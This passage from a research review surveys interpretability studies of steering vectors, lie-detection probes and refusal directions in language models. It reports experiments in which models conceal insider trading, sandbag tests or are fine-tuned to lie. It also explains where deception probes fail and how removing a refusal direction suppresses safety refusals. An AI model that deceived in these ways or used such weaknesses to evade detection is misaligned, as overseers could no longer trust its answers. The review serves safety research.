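- **Responsiveness**, $\sigma_p(r)$: how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. If the concept's tokens have a total probability $q$, this equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 for $q = 0.5$ but only 0.03 for $q = 0.001$.
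- **Alignment**, $\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$: whether the change favours the concept's tokens. If it is negative, steering suppresses the concept.

Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for different contexts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2, so a fixed vector cannot match the best direction in every context.

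Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. These steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and detected concepts almost as accurately, with a median accuracy of 90.4% compared with 93.8%.

Some vectors are predictably more reliable than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour are well separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) confirms the link with separation across model families. These findings are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's. Behaviours that separate well tend to be easier to steer, but for any one behaviour, the direction that separates best may still be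 the wrong one to add. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found this with conflicts between system and user instructions. The average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, steered the model, although another direction separated the activations better.

### Steering as evidence of use

Successful steering proves that the later layers respond to a direction on the prompts and at the strength tested, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Strong steering can also break the model. In one setting in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, yet the automatic check still gave a score. The effect must also exceed that of a suitable control, and a random direction may be too weak a control. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines a stricter one, built from the same data with randomised signs, and measures how closely it still aligns with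 the target direction.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a single direction reliably changes the language in which several models reply. Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it. Removing this one strongly affected the output language in some settings but did not completely erase it, so the models also represent language in other ways.

Failed steering is harder to interpret. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that Gemma's activations encode whether an earlier gain or loss is final or only on paper, but steering along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's risky choices. The model may not use this information when it chooses, or the researchers may have added the wrong direction, or added it at the wrong layer or token. Shafran and Geva show how much the token can matter. For the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green.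 Box A's color is", they estimate that adding a direction for green at the earlier word "green" would raise the probability of the answer "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last token.

Steering can fail even with information that the model uses. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes could read a model's errors on medical questions from its activations, but adding a fixed vector to the activations did not correct the errors. Erasing the same information with LEACE lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and the damage was specific to that direction, so the model seems to depend on something the direction carries.

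## Lies and deception

A lie detector only has to read a concept, so it can work even if nobody can steer the model along the same direction. However, training it requires examples of lies, and it is often hard to tell whether a model's false statement is a lie.

### What counts as a lie

A model lies when it states something it represents as false. If it repeats a wrong fact it has learned, it is making an honest mistake. To tell the two apart, researchers usually ask the same question several times without giving the model a reason to lie, and treat a consistent answer as what it believes.

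Role-play and pretence make it harder to decide what counts as a lie. If a system prompt tells a model to play a flat-earther and the model denies that the Earth is round, its answer contradicts the one it gives by default but fits the character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie, because the user receives the same falsehood whatever the model's reason. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) warns that the model may have sincerely adopted the character's belief, in which case it isn't lying.

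Models trained to say false things raise a similar problem. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green may still represent it as blue, may now represent it as green, or may have learned to say "green" without any belief about the color. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One model, fine-tuned to treat every user as female and deny it, assumed that the user was male in 23% of new situations.

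Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need to evaluate such detectors, because they can't confidently label examples as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model lied requires some way of detecting the lie, so test sets contain only lies that some method can already detect.

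### Training on instructions to deceive

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training a probe on instructions instead of lies. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained the probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model had been given. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the probe's input left out the last five tokens, so it might include "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that would make the sentence true or false.

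Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on much richer scenarios, including ones in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on tests of its abilities ("sandbagging"), or played a character with a reason to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught 96% of the deceptive answers in the role-playing set.

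When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the probe classifies an answer by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if lies are rare. Suppose a model lies in one answer out of 1,000. Among 100,000 answers, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so 93% of its alarms would be false.

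### Seven datasets of lies

Kretschmar and colleagues tested similar probes on a wider range of lies in Liars' Bench (2025). *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, written by four open-weight models. The benchmark's main probe is also trained on honest and dishonest instructions. It reads layer 20 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, and Al Zami and colleagues trained another probe the same way at layer 40. The table gives both probes' AUROCs on six of the datasets.

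| Dataset | What the model lies about | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, to convince the user of something false | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | Facts, because a prompt encourages it | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Its own illegal trade | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm pressure, choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
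| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.52 |

A probe could fail on a dataset because deception is not linearly decodable there, because models represent several kinds of deception in different directions, or because the probe learned another concept from its training data.

On lies about hazardous knowledge, the probes seem to detect denials of knowledge rather than deception. The layer-20 probe has an AUROC of 0.12, so the activations do distinguish lies from honest answers, but the probe tends to score the lies as more honest. However, 125 of the 139 lies are denials such as "I do not know the answer", compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A classifier that flagged every denial as a lie would therefore have an AUROC of 0.916. The layer-20 probe probably scores denials as honest, and the layer-40 probe as dishonest, whether or not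 they are true.

To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these, the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.78. Only 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.73, so the probe's result is unlikely to be chance, but it is not far above what random directions can reach. Random directions can probably score this high because the lies and the honest answers respond to different questions, so their activations differ in many ways.

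They also built a direction for whether the model knows an answer, without using any lies. They asked 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and put the same denial after each. The difference of means between the two groups scored 0.79 on the identical sentences in Llama and 0.84 in Mistral. It barely beat the random directions in Qwen and did not beat them in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. A false denial may therefore be readable as a denial plus a separate sign that the model knows the answer.

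The choice questions have a more basic problem, which is that many of the labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the labels for Llama, and it disagreed with 34% of those marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If all the disputed labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77:

$$\frac{0.66 + 0.87}{2} \approx 0.77.$$

The checking model can also make mistakes, but a low score on this dataset says little about whether deception is linear.

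A probe with a good AUROC can still miss most lies when its threshold allows few false positives. The layer-40 probe ranked the answers about hazardous knowledge well, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it caught none of the 139 lies. The best of six detectors in the same study was a difference of means between deceptive and honest role-play. Its average AUROC on the first five datasets was 0.90, but it caught only 47% of the lies there, even with a separate threshold for each dataset that flagged 1% of its honest answers.

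### Linear and non-linear probes

If deception were encoded in a form that linear probes can't read, a more flexible probe should help. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained their main probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and dishonest replies, and tested them on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. One probe was quadratic:

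$$f(h) = w \cdot h + h^\top W h + b.$$

The middle term contains products of activation values, so this probe can compute an exclusive or, which a linear probe cannot do. Each table cell gives the AUROC at 20% of the model's depth, then at 66%.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Quadratic | Difference of means | Logistic regression trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.44 | 1.00, 1.00 |
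| Gender secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.62, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The quadratic probe beat logistic regression in three of the eight comparisons, and in all three it was still worse than chance. A flexible probe trained on the same examples can learn the same wrong concept, so this result alone doesn't show that deception is represented linearly. The linear probes in the last column are better evidence. They were trained on one half of each test dataset and were almost perfect on the other half of two datasets. They read a different token, after the model has answered "No" to the question "Was your last response deceptive?", so the comparison with the other columns isn't exact. They may also rely on quirks of each dataset, such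 as its topics or, for hazardous knowledge, the denials. Still, none of these results requires a non-linear representation of deception.

DolusChat has three kinds of dishonest reply: fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on each kind and found that none was consistently best. At the shallower layer, the probe trained on omissions did best on lies about hazardous knowledge, and the one trained on exaggerations did best on the convincing game. Training on a mixture of all three never gave the best result. If each kind of lie had its own direction, a probe should work best on lies like those it was trained on, but it isn't clear which of the three kinds a false denial of knowledge resembles.

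### What the training contrast teaches

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to measure which training choices matter most, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the replies, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. Results were similar on Llama-3.3-70B, where the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. The experiment compared only three layers, so the small effect of the layer in Gemma doesn't contradict the reversals in Liars' Bench.

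They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, forgery and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained with the original honest-or-dishonest pair had an average AUROC of 0.69. Using the pair that did best on separate validation examples raised the average to 0.72, and choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.80. The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly. The original probe scored 0.37 on these questions, and a probe trained with a pair about convenient but inaccurate answers scored 0.70.

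The figure of 0.80 is too optimistic, because the researchers chose each pair by its results on the test data, and one dataset has only 54 answers. But the choice of pairs isn't arbitrary, since when they split each dataset in half, the best pair on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deception and that developers should train a probe for the kind that worries them. A test on generated examples of each kind gives mixed support for this conclusion. The probe meant for a given kind beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the three best for that kind in only 8. Scores from the probes for six kinds, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, were also highly correlated, at 0.85 on average. Models may well represent more than one kind of deception, but these results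 don't support the claim that each of the 16 has its own direction.

The instructions matter much more than the facts, but this doesn't justify the researchers' further conclusion that the probes detect an intention to deceive. The training replies are identical, so a probe has to detect some effect of the instruction, but that effect could be an intention, a character or a style of writing. The original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role.

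Linear probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Non-linearity is therefore unlikely to explain the original probe's failures.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that a training set can contain useful directions that an ordinary probe does not use. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from role-playing scenarios. It scored 0.71 on a test in which the model has to report on insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging. They then computed 100 principal components of the training activations, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most, and searched for a small subset that would make the probe transfer better.

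A probe restricted to about 15 components for each test reached 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to the 0.94 and 0.87 of probes trained on the test datasets. Its weights still came only from the role-playing data, so those data contained a contrast that transfers. The ordinary probe relied mostly on other components, which suggests that it had learned features of the role-playing scenarios.

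But the search used labels from the test datasets, so a developer could not repeat it for an unknown kind of lie. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each component from example texts and rate how well the component would generalise. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC to 0.88 on the reports but only to 0.66 on sandbagging. Only five components appeared in more than one of the sets selected for the three test datasets, so the tests may involve partly different kinds of deception.

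### Characters who believe falsehoods

von Klinski and colleagues tried to find out what earlier probes had learned instead of deception. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They kept 8,916 answers in which the assistant was right and the character was wrong.

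Every false answer followed a character prompt, so a probe could identify the false answers from the system prompt alone. The researchers therefore also put the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. They added three tests in which the true answer conflicts with something else a probe might detect. In the first, false examples make the true answer less likely; in the second, it contradicts what the character privately believes; and in the third, it breaks an instruction. For example, if the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe has to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

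The table shows the AUROCs of five of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | True answer unlikely | True answer against character's belief | True answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
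| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five earlier probes tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. The only earlier probe that passed this test was a direction taken from a model's answers to "Are you being deceptive?", and it got two of the other four tests backwards. The probes had learned from their training data to detect obedience, at least in part.

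The "Did you lie?" probe shows why the separate tests are useful. After a flat-earther prompt, it tends to rate the statement that the Earth is round as the lie. A flat-earther who said this would be lying, but the probe doesn't seem to track the character's beliefs, since it scored 0.99 when the true answer contradicted only the character's private belief. Saying that the Earth is round also disobeys the prompt, which fits the probe's low score in the last column. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because on Gemma 4 31B the same type of probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 when both answers followed a character prompt.

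The researchers trained the new probe, which is also linear, on simple true and false statements, their negations, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. They labelled correct replies to these questions as true even though they disobeyed the instruction, so obedience was no longer a reliable sign of truth. The probe's perfect scores on the special tests are unsurprising given this training, but the training data did not include the 15 characters. The probe's AUROC on the characters' answers was at least 0.90 on all three models.

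This is the clearest evidence that a failure came from the training data, because better data fixed it while the probe stayed linear. However, the new probe detects something closer to truth than to deception. Its training data contain nothing about what the model knows of itself or the user, and there is no reason to expect it to flag an answer that misleads by omission.

### Lies from training

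The lies that have been hardest for probes to detect so far come from models that researchers trained to lie and then checked for the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models by fine-tuning two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some treat every user as a woman (or as a man) but deny knowing the user's gender. Others make deliberate mistakes in mathematics or invent citations. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They also checked that some of the models used the belief in new situations. For example, one model chose the feminine form of the verb when it was asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French.

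New probes were trained for every model, using honest and dishonest instructions or the answers to "Did you lie?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a probe classifies correctly, so chance is 0.5.

| | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
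| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A language model that read the reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected conversations whose reasoning showed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had caused the decline by giving an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its system prompt. The probe trained on instructions still did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68, so fine-tuning isn't needed to explain its failure. It had apparently learned something that doesn't apply to keeping a secret. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted secret, and the researchers attribute its decline on the trained liars to the fine-tuning.

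Each fine-tuned model had its own probe, so a general shift in its activations can't explain this decline. The models may represent lies they were trained to tell differently from lies they are instructed to tell, which would be evidence for several kinds of deception. Alternatively, a fine-tuned model may deny its secret automatically, without representing the denial as a lie. Its written reasoning is evidence against this, but not decisive, because the fine-tuning data also included such reasoning.

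## Refusal and recognition of harm

Refusal is easier to label than deception, because a reader can usually tell from a reply whether the model refused. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction largely determined whether the chat models they tested refused a request. Later studies found other directions that affect refusal, and evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

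### One strong direction and several weaker ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for refusal directions in what safety training changes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, many of them disguised as fiction or role-play, and compared its activations before and after. They approximated the change by

$$h_{\text{after}} \approx W h_{\text{before}} + b.$$

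If the training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so they split $W - I$ into perpendicular directions and ranked these by how much of the change each accounts for. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, one direction accounted for almost all of the change in the first ten layers, and the number of directions needed peaked around layer 20.

In later layers, the strongest direction predicted refusal about as well as a trained probe and responded mainly to words for harmful subjects. Some weaker directions responded to how the request was framed. One responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and counteracted the strongest direction of a later layer. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, common in role-play prompts, and reinforced that later direction. When a third was removed, the model stopped refusing one type of disguised request but still refused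 the others.

These weaker directions may reflect the training data more than refusal in general, because the data contained exactly these disguises. The method also can't find a concept of harm that the model learned in pretraining and that safety training didn't change.

In early layers, the trained probe predicted refusal better than the strongest direction did. The best of the top 100 directions came closer to the probe's accuracy, although all 100 had a cosine similarity near zero with the probe. Pan and colleagues conclude that the probe blends several safety features. This is plausible, since an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of them. Picking the best of 100 directions inflates accuracy, but the best of 100 directions from the fine-tuned model's activations did not predict refusal.

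### Cones and independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions so that adding one would make refusal more likely, and removing it would make refusal less likely without changing the answers to harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the usual difference-of-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference of means therefore seems to contain something besides refusal.

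They then looked for whole regions of directions that meet both conditions. A cone consists of all combinations of some perpendicular directions $b_i$ with weights that are not negative:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

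A cone could appear even if refusal depended only on an activation's component along a single direction $r$. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with $r$, and adding any of them would increase that component. Removing them is a stricter test. If an activation points along $r$, removing one of the five reduces its component along $r$ by only a fifth, because $0.45^2 \approx 0.2$. Removing directions in the cones also reduced refusal, which is hard to explain if refusal depends on only one direction.

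Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers. Suppose a layer adds half of an activation's first number to its second, so that (2, 1) becomes (2, 2). If we set the first number to zero beforehand, the layer leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and the second number ends up at 1 instead of 2. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the difference of means or a trained direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

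They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ considered,

$$\cos(h^l, u) = \cos(h^l_{-v}, u) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h^l, v) = \cos(h^l_{-u}, v),$$

where $h^l_{-v}$ is the activation when the experimenter removes $v$ at each layer. Cosine similarity also depends on the activation's length, but removing one direction out of thousands usually changes the length little.

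They penalised violations of this criterion during training and found several directions approximately independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each still affected refusal more than random directions did, though each further direction had a smaller effect. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they act on partly different mechanisms. However, the researchers acknowledge that training all the directions towards the same target replies may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

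These results are compatible with the 2024 finding. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) confirmed on two models that one direction is enough to produce or suppress refusal of harmful requests, and that adding more directions helps little. They also found that different methods yield different directions that work about equally well, so the sufficient direction is not unique.

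### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Researchers typically find a refusal direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful requests that it refuses with those on harmless requests that it accepts, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by adding harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. The table shows whether the activations for each added group resembled those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones.

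| Exception | Last token of the request | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations a few tokens later grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the earlier position and the refusal direction from the later one had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

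Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. These are their examples:

| Intervention | Request to make a cake | Request to make a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Harmfulness direction added | Certainly | |
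| Harmfulness direction subtracted | | No |
| Refusal direction added | No | No |

The cake example alone doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is both the right answer and a typical way to begin a refusal. The bomb example is more informative because the answer changes from "Certainly" to "No". If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

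Commenting on a forum post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act at a shallow level, by making words typical of refusals more likely. They added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the steered model sometimes declines and sometimes says something like "No".

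A probe at the end of the prompt may be detecting a coming refusal, in which case it will miss harmful requests that the model is about to accept. Zhao and colleagues instead built a detector from the activations at the end of the request. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasively worded harmful requests, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple the harm and refusal directions.

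### Refusing and not knowing

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because they lack the knowledge to answer. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) compared this behaviour, called epistemic abstention, with refusal for safety. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference-of-means directions for the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.049 across layers and a maximum of 0.183. At the layers where the safety direction was strongest, the cosine similarity was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B.

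Aaliyan also removed the safety direction from the Llama model. The safety refusal rate fell from 0.98 to 0.16, while the abstention rate rose from 0.82 to 0.88, a change that could be due to chance. This is stronger evidence for a separation than the cosine similarities. The reverse test provides weaker evidence because removing the epistemic direction had little effect even on abstention, although a probe could identify abstention perfectly on held-out examples.

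Son and colleagues found more overlap between safety refusals and knowledge-based refusals in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared the two using prompts that shared a template. Their directions shared a dominant component and differed mainly in late layers. Probes trained on safety refusals transferred to knowledge-based refusals better than the reverse.

Both results could be right. Suppose the safety direction is (1, 3, 0) and the epistemic direction is (1, 0, 3), where the first component is a shared tendency to decline and the other two reflect the topics of the prompts. Their cosine similarity is only 0.1. Removing the safety direction from an activation of (1, 0, 3) lowers the shared component from 1 to 0.9, so abstention would hardly change. Using prompts that share a template would shrink the topic components. If these were 0.5 instead of 3, the cosine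 similarity would be 0.8. Aaliyan's results therefore show that the two behaviours have different dominant directions, but they don't rule out a smaller shared component.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether suppressing an abstention direction weakens the refusal of harmful requests. It derives this direction only from harmless questions that have no answer. The paper's title indicates that suppressing it does weaken refusal.

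### Eleven reasons to decline

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or abilities.

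Joad and colleagues interpret cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as a sign that the directions are distinct. However, they computed most of the directions by subtracting the average activation for the same pool of harmless prompts. This common starting point alone could produce similarities of about 0.5, as it could for the directions from French to German and from French to Spanish. The similarities are weak evidence both for a shared concept of refusal and for separate ones.

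Adding any of the directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the trade-off was nearly the same for each direction. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model declined, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A sparse autoencoder analysis fits this pattern because some features were active in many categories and others in only a few.

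Refusing because of an instruction seems to differ from refusing for safety reasons. Wang, Miehling and colleagues told models to refuse every request, even harmless ones. Removing the safety direction hardly affected these refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing up to five directions derived from refusing and compliant replies also had little effect, while in Qwen2.5-3B, removing such directions made the text incoherent. The researchers infer that general refusal has a richer geometry. But they derived these directions from the end of finished replies, long after the model had begun to refuse or comply, so the directions may reflect features of refusal text rather than the cause of refusal.

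Refusal directions vary less with language than with the reason for refusing. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction taken from one language in which a model had learned to refuse also worked in other languages.

### Kinds of harm

According to Zhao and colleagues, harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, seem to find the opposite. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights, so the 55 probes were almost the same.

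Each of the 55 probes learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts of one kind from ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A direction for "not an Alpaca instruction" would have helped with every one of these tasks, so the probes may have partly detected that difference instead of harm. The probes for weapons and for data theft both gave high scores to "Fairfield", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which supports this suspicion. Average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data of the same kind and 0.65 on other datasets. When the researchers removed each probe's direction and trained new probes, the new probes were also highly accurate, so a single direction doesn't contain everything a probe could use.

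In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues tracked seven kinds of harm across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished assistant. For each kind, they used up to 1,000 prompts and took the difference between the model's mean layer-15 activations on harmful prompts and on Alpaca instructions.

The directions already had a high AUROC in the untrained network. That network can't have had a concept of harm, but its activations depended on the tokens in the prompt, which was enough to separate the two datasets. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, some early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy violations stayed near the maximum. Only test sets in which harmful and harmless requests shared their phrasing gave an AUROC that started close to chance in the untrained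 network and rose fairly steadily with training.

The directions for the seven kinds of harm never merged into one. Those for violence, drugs and several crimes stayed close together, while the one for privacy remained furthest from the rest. Most of this arrangement formed early in pretraining, and some was present before any training, which again suggests that vocabulary plays a part. The largest later shift came during supervised fine-tuning, which turned the base model into an assistant. All seven directions changed together, so the shift may have been a general reorganisation of the activations.

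Steering gives a better idea of when the directions become meaningful. The researchers added directions from different checkpoints to the finished model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of questions without steering. Directions from the earliest checkpoints produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect. Directions from about 100,000 steps onwards changed the refusal rate modestly, and those from after fine-tuning changed it strongly. A usable harmfulness direction therefore seems to exist well before a model learns to refuse. Adding the directions could raise refusals to nearly 100%, but subtracting them lowered the rate only a little, which is expected if harmfulness is one of several reasons to refuse.

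### Probes for harmful requests

*False Sense of Security*, by Wang and colleagues, shows that probes for harmful requests can depend on phrasing. In a test of trigger words such as "kill", the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest as malicious. Larger models did not help. A probe trained on the BeaverTails dataset recognised 29% of HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 13% on the 70B version. The probes read the last token of the prompt at the last layer, which may be a poor place to look for harm if Zhao and colleagues are right.

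Google DeepMind faced the same problems in a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having a second language model read every request could double the cost of running the system, while a probe adds very little because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway.

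Their simplest probe averages a linear score over all $n$ tokens of the prompt:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

Averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If ten harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −1, the average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens.

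The other architectures differ mainly in how they combine the tokens:

- **Moving average.** The weights $w$ are the same as before, but the probe computes a running average that favours recent tokens and takes its maximum.
- **Attention.** A small neural network first turns each activation $x_j$ into $y_j$. The probe then averages the scores $v_h \cdot y_j$ with learned weights proportional to $e^{q_h \cdot y_j}$, and adds the results of several such heads $h$.
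- **MultiMax.** Each head uses only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text cannot dilute the score: $f = \sum_h \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$.
- **Rolling attention.** The probe takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

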